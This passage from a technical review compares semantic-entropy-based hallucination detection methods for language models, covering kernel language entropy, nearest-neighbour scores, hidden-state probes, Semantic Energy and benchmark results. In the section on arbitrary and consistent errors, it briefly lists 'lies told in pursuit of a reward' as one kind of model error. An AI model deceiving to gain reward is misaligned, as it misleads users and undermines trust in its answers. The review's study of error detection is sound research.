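| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.840 |

Replacing the 2023 formula helped more than steering did on all three datasets. The difference was very large on TruthfulQA, where questions call for whole-sentence answers and the 2023 formula did worse than chance. On CoQA, the many extra clusters hardly improved error detection.

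Park and Cho steer the model while it is writing. At each step they lower the probability of tokens that would make the new answer resemble an earlier one:

ln q(token) = ln p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer) + constant

The similarity comes from an entailment judge retrained slightly to handle unfinished sentences, and λ sets how strongly similarity to earlier answers lowers the probability of a new one. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.9 and "London" 0.1, and the first answer was "Paris". If the similarity is 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "London", λ = 2 raises the probability of "London" from 0.1 to 0.45. The importance weights are then 1.64 for "Paris" and 0.22 for "London".

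Uneven weights reduce the value of a sample, since a few heavily weighted answers can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Park and Cho's effective sample size stayed above 40% of the actual number, so their 16 answers were worth more than six independent ones. They also add a control variate, a correction that uses the strings' surprisals to reduce noise. In their main formula, this correction is always zero because it subtracts a weighted average from the same values that produced the average. A control variate can help only if its mean comes from a separate source.

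With 16 answers from LLaMA 3, their method raised the AUROC over ordinary sampling from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on TruthfulQA. It is slower than ordinary sampling because each answer depends on all the earlier ones, so the model must write them one after another instead of in parallel.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy and stops sampling once the estimate is certain enough. With small sampling budgets, this method needs about half as many samples as existing methods to detect errors about as well.

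Steered samples don't work with estimators that rely on cluster sizes, because the discrete formula, the Good-Turing count and the Chao-Shen correction assume independent draws from the model's own distribution. Steering produces single-answer clusters by design, which would inflate the Good-Turing and Chao-Shen estimates of unseen meanings.

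## Measures that use graded similarity or the model's internal state

Clustering treats two answers as either the same or completely different. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" as equally different from "granny smith" and "house". If the three answers are equally likely, their semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, the same as for three unrelated answers.

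Strict entailment affects longer answers most, because it puts them in separate clusters when they differ only in small details. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a model's answers and the number of clusters they formed.

### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin and colleagues replace the clusters with a matrix of similarities. Each row and each column stands for one sampled answer, and each entry gives the similarity of two answers. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to one (a trace of one), find its eigenvalues, and calculate

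KLE = − Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

The eigenvalues λ_i of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Their sum equals the trace, which is one here. If none is negative, they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. Physicists call the result the von Neumann entropy and use it for quantum systems.

For two answers with similarity s, the scaled matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

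| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Equivalent number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 nats | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows agree with semantic entropy, which has no way to express the middle one.

A judge's raw verdicts don't always produce a usable matrix. For the BSkyB question, "in 1998" matched both "on 1 October 1998" and "in March 1998", which did not match each other. Entering 1 for a match and 0 otherwise gives a negative eigenvalue, which has no logarithm. Nikitin and colleagues therefore use the verdicts to build a network and derive the similarities from that. For each pair of answers, DeBERTa gives a verdict in both directions. Entailment counts 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the sum is the weight W_ij of the link. The similarities are then the entries of

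K = e^(−tL), with L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each answer's links. This is the heat kernel. If one places heat on one answer and lets it flow along the links for a time t, the entries show how much reaches each of the others. None of its eigenvalues is ever negative.

With the default t = 0.3, the three BSkyB answers have an entropy of 0.98 nats in any order, between 0.73 for three equivalent answers and 1.10 for three contradictory ones. No answer has to go into one cluster or another. But three equivalent answers should have an entropy of zero, so the value is no longer an entropy of meanings. The same calculation for ten answers makes the difference plainer:

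| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | KLE, heat kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
| All pairs neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Two groups of five that contradict each other | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| All pairs contradictory | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The two measures rank the middle rows in opposite orders. For ten elaborations of one idea, the lower KLE value describes the outputs better. But a judge may also return "neutral" for ten unrelated guesses about a protein's function, since a protein can have several functions, and the low KLE value is then misleading.

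Nikitin and colleagues prove that KLE generalises semantic entropy: for any clustering, there is a matrix whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. In this matrix, entries between clusters are zero, and every entry within a cluster of m answers with probability p is p/m. Each cluster contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to its probability. For example, nine answers for Paris and one for London give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. The theorem does not cover the heat kernel at its default setting, which is a different matrix. The KLE-full variant averages the two matrices.

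A large value of t spreads the heat evenly and pushes the entropy towards zero for almost any network. To choose t without labelled data, Nikitin and colleagues add links to an empty network one by one and reject values of t that make the entropy fall towards zero early. The entropy detected errors about as well with t chosen this way as with t tuned on labelled questions.

KLE requires only the text of the answers, except when the KLE-full variant takes its cluster probabilities from the model. Ten answers require 90 entailment tests because each pair is tested in both directions. Calculating the eigenvalues adds negligible computation.

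The heat-kernel version beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems. The advantage was marginal for models without instruction training. Nguyen and colleagues later found no advantage. Averaged over five question sets, the heat-kernel version scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on six models, level with discrete semantic entropy or up to 0.03 below it. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Nikitin and colleagues asked for complete sentences, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answers, which leave less partial similarity to measure.

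### A nearest-neighbour score

Nguyen and colleagues' own measure, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), does without eigenvalues. For M answers and a similarity function f, it is

SNNE = − (1/M) × Σ_i ln Σ_j exp( f(s_i, s_j) / τ )

An answer with close neighbours has a large inner sum and lowers the score. The exponential gives close neighbours more weight than distant ones, so a single odd answer affects the score less than it would in a plain average. The parameter τ controls the strength of this effect and defaults to 1.

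The formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy if exp(f/τ) is 1/M for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, because the inner sum is then the cluster's share of the sample. With the default f, the score isn't an entropy in any unit. Ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten answers with no words in common score −2.46, so only the ranking of questions by score is meaningful.

The default similarity function f is Rouge-L, so the score depends on word overlap despite the "semantic" in its name. Under Rouge-L, "The capital of France is Paris" is more similar to "The capital of France is Rome" than to "France's capital is Paris". SNNE is therefore lower for the contradictory pair (−1.61) than for the paraphrases (−1.51), so the contradiction counts as less uncertain. As τ approaches zero, only exact repeats affect the ranking, which then matches the ranking by plug-in string entropy.

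Even so, SNNE detected errors better than discrete semantic entropy did for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.04 in average AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B, SNNE reached 0.83 and discrete semantic entropy 0.79. Varying τ from 0.1 to 100 changed the score by less than 0.01. Word overlap probably works well here because the answers were very short, four or five words on average for the newer models, and most of those words convey the answer itself. The grading may also have helped, because an answer counted as correct if enough of its words matched the reference.

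Nguyen and colleagues also tested summaries and translations, comparing three choices of f: word overlap (Rouge-L), entailment scores and embeddings. Word overlap did best on summaries, and it matched or beat embeddings on translations. Rouge-L was also one of the two quality scores that defined a good output, which may have favored word overlap, but word overlap still did best on summaries under the other score, which uses embeddings.

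SNNE needs only text, and with Rouge-L it needs no judge, so sampling the answers takes nearly all the computation. Another version weights the outer sum by length-normalised string probabilities, so it requires access to them. It scored at most 0.01 higher on the question sets.

### Counting meanings from a network's spectrum

A different use of eigenvalues gives a number of meanings instead of an entropy. Lin, Trivedi and Sun introduced the measure, U_EigV, in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). It starts from a matrix W of similarities between 0 and 1, usually the average of the judge's entailment probabilities in the two directions, and uses the normalised form of L:

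L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U_EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

where I is the identity matrix and λ_k are the eigenvalues of L. If the answers form clean groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between them, L has one eigenvalue of zero per group and the rest are 1. Each group then adds exactly 1 to the sum. With intermediate similarities, the result is a fractional count. For two answers with similarity s, it is 2/(1 + s), provided each answer has similarity 1 with itself. That gives 2 meanings for s = 0, 1.11 for s = 0.8, and 1 for s = 1. *Position* (2026), a paper that compares uncertainty measures to clustering, calls this implicit clustering, because the small eigenvalues are the same ones that spectral clustering uses to decide how many groups there are.

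The count ignores how common each meaning is. Ten answers split five to five and ten split nine to one both give 2, although their semantic entropies are 0.69 and 0.33 nats. Because it estimates the number of meanings in the sample, a network estimate of this kind suits McCabe and colleagues' hybrid estimator. On its own, it can't distinguish a model that divides evenly between two answers from one that usually gives the same answer and occasionally gives another. It requires the same access and computation as KLE.

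### Kernels on embeddings

Sentence embeddings can supply the similarity matrix without any entailment tests. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use

k(a, b) = exp( −γ × ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² )

where φ(a) is the embedding of answer a, scaled to length one, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two embeddings. They divide the matrix by the number of answers and take the von Neumann entropy. The parameter γ decides how close two answers must be to count as similar, and published values vary a great deal. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses γ = 1 and notes that Walha and colleagues used 100 in one of their experiments. For two answers, the choice has these effects:

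| Cosine similarity | Entropy with γ = 1 | Entropy with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 0.8 | 0.45 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.06 nats | 0.68 nats |

At γ = 100, even close paraphrases count as different, and the measure nearly equals the plug-in string entropy. For any γ, it has the same ceiling of ln M nats as the plug-in estimate and the same downward bias in small samples.

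At γ = 1 the danger is instead that contradictory answers are scored as similar, which makes the entropy too low. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general sentence encoder gave each original and its altered version an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.28 nats instead of 0.69. Entailment judges made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris."

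Hoche and colleagues argue that these methods are limited more by how answers are compared than by the formula applied afterwards. They trained an encoder that takes each answer together with its question. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had a larger model mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two right answers closer together than a right and a wrong one. Using this encoder in existing measures, including semantic entropy and KLE, improved them in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method, and the encoder takes no more compute than other embedding methods. But the training relies on all right answers to a question meaning the same thing, which isn't true for a request like "Name a piece by Beethoven", and it never compares two wrong answers.

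*SAGE* (2026) offers a simpler fix for tasks with a definite final answer. It combines embedding similarity with a check on whether the final answers are equivalent, so pairs with different final answers get a lower similarity score even if their wording is close.

Walha and colleagues also use the entropy to separate two causes of variation, an ambiguous question and a model that doesn't know the answer. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarified versions of the question, and the model under test answers each one ten times. Then

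entropy of all answers = average entropy within each clarification + remainder

The remainder can't be negative and measures the ambiguity. If the model always names the same team for one reading of the question and the same player for the other, the entropy within each clarification is zero and all of the entropy comes from the question's ambiguity. The amount of variation depends on which clarifications GPT-4o writes.

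On AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions, the remainder identified ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.86 for both models tested. The same decomposition with clusters in place of embeddings reached 0.72 and 0.70. The total entropy was better than ordinary semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, scoring 0.92 against 0.85 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA, but it used up to 100 answers per question instead of ten. The cluster version with the same clarifications scored 0.89, so most of the gain came from the clarifications and extra answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the kernel and cluster versions were within 0.003 of each other.

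### The Rényi spectrum

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, change both the matrix and the entropy formula. They multiply embedding similarity and two-way entailment scores, each raised to the power 0.5, so that two answers count as close only if both measures agree. From the resulting network they calculate each answer's degree of membership in K overlapping groups. They average the embeddings within each group and build a matrix from these averages. In place of the usual entropy they use the Rényi entropy of order α:

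H_α = ln( Σ_i λ_i^α ) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the von Neumann entropy. A larger α gives more weight to large eigenvalues and less to small ones, which may be noise. For eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, the order-2 entropy is 0.20 nats, while the von Neumann entropy is 0.33. With clean clusters, the order-2 entropy is −ln P₂, where P₂ is the probability that two random answers mean the same thing.

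Averaged over four question sets with ten answers per question, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | KLE | U_EigV | Average dissimilarity | Rényi spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

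The Rényi method has the highest average for every model, but its lead over average dissimilarity is only 0.004 to 0.006. Average dissimilarity is one minus the mean of all pairwise similarities and needs no eigenvalues. Li and Du also chose α = 2 after trying six values on the same four question sets, which slightly favours their method. On Llama-3.2-1B, an α close to 1 scored 0.796, and assigning each answer to a single group scored 0.794.

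The method calculates group memberships from eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, and reversing a sign changes the memberships. Two programs can therefore give different values for the same answers unless the software fixes the signs by some rule. The method needs only text as input, but it requires both an embedding model and an entailment judge. Its output is the entropy of a matrix of group averages and can't exceed ln K, so it doesn't estimate the entropy of meanings.

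### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

All the measures so far require several answers to every question. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) avoids this by applying the von Neumann entropy to the alternative tokens that a model could have chosen within one answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* goes further and predicts semantic entropy directly from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small model trained on these numbers. The training works as follows:

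1. Have the model answer a question once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and store the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, cluster them, and calculate the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then label each entropy "high" or "low". The threshold is the one that makes the values within the two groups as similar as possible.
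4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state into a probability that the entropy is high.

The probe can be trained and used without knowing the right answers. After training, scoring a new question takes one generated answer and one weighted sum. The probe can also use the last token of the question instead, with slightly lower accuracy, so a system can decline a question before generating an answer.

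On short answers, probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. The mix of questions in BioASQ explains some of the highest values. Many are yes-no questions, which allow few meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the question type. A separate experiment makes it unlikely that probes rely only on question type. *Semantic Entropy Probes* gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, and the probe's predictions fell too, though it had been trained without such passages.

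Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as accuracy probes, which are trained directly on which answers were right, when the questions were like those in the training data. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had a higher average AUROC, by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and 0.02 to 0.06 for long ones. One possible reason is that accuracy probes learn which topics a model handles well in a particular dataset, and that knowledge doesn't transfer to other datasets. Sampling ten answers and computing their semantic entropy still detected errors better than either probe.

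The method requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. It outputs the probability that the entropy is above a threshold, not the entropy in nats, and the threshold depends on the training questions. The estimate also applies only to the sampling settings used in training, so a probe trained on answers sampled at temperature 1 doesn't estimate the variation of a system that runs at 0.3. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same method to agents, using it on a model that has just read the results of a web search.

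### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree, including when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to separate such cases with the model's logits. A logit z is the raw score that the model computes for each token before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^z / Z, where Z is the sum of e^z over the vocabulary

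Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 17.8 give the first token a probability of 0.9, and so do logits of 10 and 7.8. Ma and colleagues hypothesise that the overall level of the logits is also informative, and that it is higher on subjects the model has seen often in training.

They sample and cluster the answers as for semantic entropy. The energy of an answer in cluster C is then

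U = − (1/M) × Σ_(s in C) (average logit of the tokens in s)

where M is the number of sampled answers. Lower energy means less uncertainty. If all the answers to two questions agree, and the average logits are 20 and 10, the semantic entropy is zero for both, but the energies are −20 and −10. If only three answers in ten belong to the cluster, an average logit of 20 gives −6. The table compares AUROCs on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese.

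| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, questions with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

On questions whose sampled answers all form one cluster, semantic entropy is constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Energy does better but is still a weak signal.

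It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the level of the logits. Rearranging the formula for the probability gives

−z = surprisal − ln Z

so the average energy of a string is its average surprisal per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, minus the average of ln Z. Surprisal alone can also separate questions on which all the answers agree, since a model may give the same answer with more or less confidence in each token. Ma and colleagues compared energy only with semantic entropy, so their results don't show whether ln Z adds anything.

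The logits also have no fixed zero point, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the standard training objective depends only on the probabilities. A large enough downward shift would make the logits negative, and an answer in a bigger cluster would then get a higher energy and look less certain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies and behave like them only because of how networks are initialised and regularised. Energies from different models are therefore not comparable, and the score is neither an entropy nor a quantity in nats. It takes about as much computation as semantic entropy but requires the raw logits, which a service that returns only text or probabilities doesn't provide.

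## What semantic entropy detects and what it misses

Researchers developed semantic entropy mainly to find answers that a model has probably got wrong. The measure depends only on how the model's answers vary, so it can find errors only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones. In published tests, its average AUROC ranges from about 0.58, not much better than chance, to 0.79, and one small test reached 0.97.

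### The standard test

Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model each question once at a low temperature and treat the reply as its best answer.
2. Mark the best answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Sample several more answers at a higher temperature, cluster them by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy.
4. Calculate the AUROC over all pairs of one wrongly and one rightly answered question, with ties counting as half.

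Suppose a model gets three questions wrong, with entropies of 1.10, 0.64 and 0 nats, and two right, with entropies of 0.33 and 0 nats. Pairing each question it got wrong with each one it got right gives six pairs. The question it got wrong has the higher entropy in four pairs, the same entropy in one and the lower entropy in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning, but only one of those answers is graded. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise, its best answer is probably right. When it is, the high entropy counts as a false alarm, even though two in five users would have received a wrong answer.

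Farquhar and colleagues add a measure closer to practical use. The model declines the questions with the highest entropy, and they calculate its accuracy on the rest. For example, a model might be able to get 70 of 100 questions right. If it declines 20, including 15 it would have got wrong, it gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, an accuracy of 81%. They summarise this accuracy over all possible cut-offs.

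### The founding results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of plain next-token predictors from Meta. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA. The sampled answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy's lead over other methods grew with model size.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models trained to follow instructions: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and simple maths), mostly in full sentences. The table shows averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

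| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| String entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

The gap of 0.10 between the two entropies suggests that variation in wording was mostly noise when looking for errors. That doesn't hold everywhere, since McCabe and colleagues later ranked plain string entropy above the usual estimates of semantic entropy. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, while the trained classifier did worse on question sets that differed from its training data. Asking the model worked better with larger models, so Farquhar and colleagues expected it might catch up with semantic entropy.

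In a small test of 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, the discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true. It also gave better accuracy on the remaining claims until about 20% had been rejected.

### Tests on newer models

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on 1,670 short-answer questions from the British membership exams for obstetricians and gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. On 105 questions whose answers were marked by specialists, semantic entropy reached 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. In a sample of that size, 0.57 is indistinguishable from chance.

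Better marking could explain part of the jump from 0.76 to 0.97. Suppose a share a of the answers marked wrong are really right, and a share b of those marked right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with entropy, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A true value of 0.97 would come out as 0.76 only if a and b added up to about 0.45. That is high for exam questions with reference answers, so the 105 questions were probably also easier to separate. Clustering succeeded for only 30% of the questions, but the scores were still informative when it was incomplete.

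*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 16 detection methods and 17 datasets. The datasets include ordinary questions, summaries, maths, code and tool use. For methods that need samples, each model gave five answers at temperature 1, which all those methods shared. GPT-4o-mini graded the best answers against reference answers.

| Model | Semantic entropy, all datasets | Perplexity, all datasets | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Perplexity, TriviaQA |
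|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.603 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.588 | 0.648 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.714 | 0.780 |

Perplexity did better than semantic entropy for every model, both overall and on TriviaQA, and it needs only one answer. In a timing test on Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 questions, compared with 444 seconds for semantic entropy. The best methods averaged 0.75 to 0.78, but they were classifiers trained on marked answers from the same datasets.

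The maths results suggest that the calculation was partly at fault. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55, while plain word overlap among the same sampled answers scored between 0.66 and 0.72. The samples therefore contained evidence about errors that semantic entropy didn't capture. One likely reason is that strict entailment rarely holds between two worked solutions, even when they reach the same result.

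The weighting may be another reason. Li, Fang and colleagues weight each sampled answer by its probability as a whole string, apparently without length normalisation. With long answers, a single string can then take nearly all the weight, so the entropy can be near zero even if no two answers agree.

None of the AUROCs in the benchmark's tables is below 0.5. With so many close to 0.5, some should have fallen below it, so the evaluation probably reversed a method's scores when they pointed in the wrong direction. If so, the AUROCs close to 0.5 overstate how well the weakest methods perform.

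*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on answers from Mistral-7B, and 0.812 for the paper's own detector, which combines 31 signals. Both figures are hard to compare with other results because they were calculated on seven pooled question sets. The error rates ranged from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. A detector given only the name of the set each question came from would score about 0.78, as calculated from the published set sizes and error rates.

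Much of the combined detector's lead may therefore come from recognising which set a question belongs to. Within single sets it scored between 0.54 and 0.75, although it also had fewer examples to train on there. Pooling the sets can make semantic entropy a worse detector, however. A yes-no question allows only two meanings, apart from responses such as refusals, so its entropy can hardly exceed 0.69 nats. Wrong answers to yes-no questions may well have lower entropy than right answers to open questions.

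Bera and colleagues also marked the answers in this test using what they call a noisy stand-in for correctness. They counted an answer as right if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a reference answer. Hoche and colleagues found that embeddings can be that close even when the key fact differs, so many wrong answers could pass.

### Arbitrary errors and consistent errors

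Semantic entropy is zero for a model that always answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and also for one that always answers "Sydney", so it can't distinguish the correct model from the wrong one. Better sampling, clustering or estimation can't fix this, because the wrong model gives the same answer every time.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They distinguish confabulations from misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They state that the method does not guarantee factual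 accuracy.

On this view, the published AUROCs understate how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the tests count consistent errors as misses. That is a fair reply, but it makes the narrower claim hard to refute, because if "arbitrary" means that the answers vary, a measure of variation will find arbitrary errors almost by definition. Users still need to know how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

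Farquhar and colleagues argue that most errors are arbitrary, or at least that arbitrary errors are a main category. In their tests, semantic entropy did better than a classifier trained on hidden states, even though such a classifier can learn to spot both arbitrary and systematic errors. The later benchmark weakens this argument because its best classifiers beat semantic entropy by 0.13 to 0.18, though some of that gap probably comes from how the benchmark calculated the entropy.

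Li, Dai and Li (2026) give a more direct count in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer questions from SQuAD, a question set based on Wikipedia articles, ten times each. For about 12% of the questions it got wrong, all ten answers were identical. The share of errors where all ten answers had the same meaning must be at least as high, because a model can also repeat a mistake in different words. Some of these errors would vary, though, if the model answered each question more times.

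Most of the method's failures must come from wrong answers that vary only a little and right answers that vary a lot, rather than from wrong answers with zero entropy. If 12% of wrong answers had zero entropy, but all other wrong answers had more and all right answers had zero, the AUROC would be 0.88 + 0.12/2 = 0.94. The method's actual AUROC for the same model on SQuAD was 0.705.

Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, because some questions have several right answers. For example, a model asked repeatedly to name a Beethoven piece may name three different ones. Li, Dai and Li give this as the reason for weak results on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

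### Training a model to vary its wording

Li, Dai and Li then tried to make repeated errors easier to detect by changing the model. They wrote several paraphrases of the right answer to each training question and used a language model to discard any set whose answers disagreed. They trained on the rest in two ways: ordinary fine-tuning with every paraphrase as a target, and preference training that taught the model to favour a list of varied paraphrases over a list of near-identical ones. The table averages the results over LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the AUROCs are also averaged over three question sets.

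| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.749 | 58% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases, then preference training | 0.761 | 58% |

In another comparison, answers counted as reliable if their entropy fell below a threshold set so that 80% of right answers passed. On NQ-Open, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% after fine-tuning on paraphrases. On SQuAD, it fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

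Although the training targets differed only in wording, both lexicographic and semantic entropy rose, and semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned a fact well gives the same answer in any phrasing, while a model that hasn't may give a different answer when its sentence starts differently.

But ordinary fine-tuning already produced about half of the largest gain, so varied wording can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning also made the models less accurate on TriviaQA. If the new errors are arbitrary, they are easy to detect, and they raise the AUROC even if every old error remains undetected. Preference training alone improved detection by 0.034 without reducing accuracy, so it avoids this problem. Li, Dai and Li also found that the entropy of a trained model's answers helps to predict the errors of the untrained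 version, which new errors couldn't explain.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long text, a model builds on its own mistakes, which can make later errors more consistent. If it has wrongly written that a physicist was born in Vienna, it will probably call her Austrian every time after that.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long answers by four Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti then compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones directly after it.

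| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, following false claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Later false claims in a run of errors had 28% to 34% lower entropy than earlier ones, and there were nearly four times as many of them. Chakrabarti says semantic entropy goes blind at this point, which overstates a drop of about a third. The comparison also covers only false claims. True claims in the same positions may have lower entropy too, because the earlier text narrows down what can follow, and the measure might then still rank false claims above true ones. Chakrabarti notes that the study did not compare detectors directly. The study does give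 a reason to distrust a single entropy threshold for a whole document, since the same value can mean different things early and late in a run of errors.

### Why the scores conflict

The way answers are marked can, by itself, change a score considerably. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) marked the same answers with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap, and with GPT-4o-mini. They counted a Rouge-L score of at least 0.3 as correct. This method rejects some correct answers and accepts some incorrect ones. For example, if the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 × 1 / 7 = 0.29 and counts as wrong.

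The table shows averages over TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open.

| Model and method | Marked by word overlap | Marked by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

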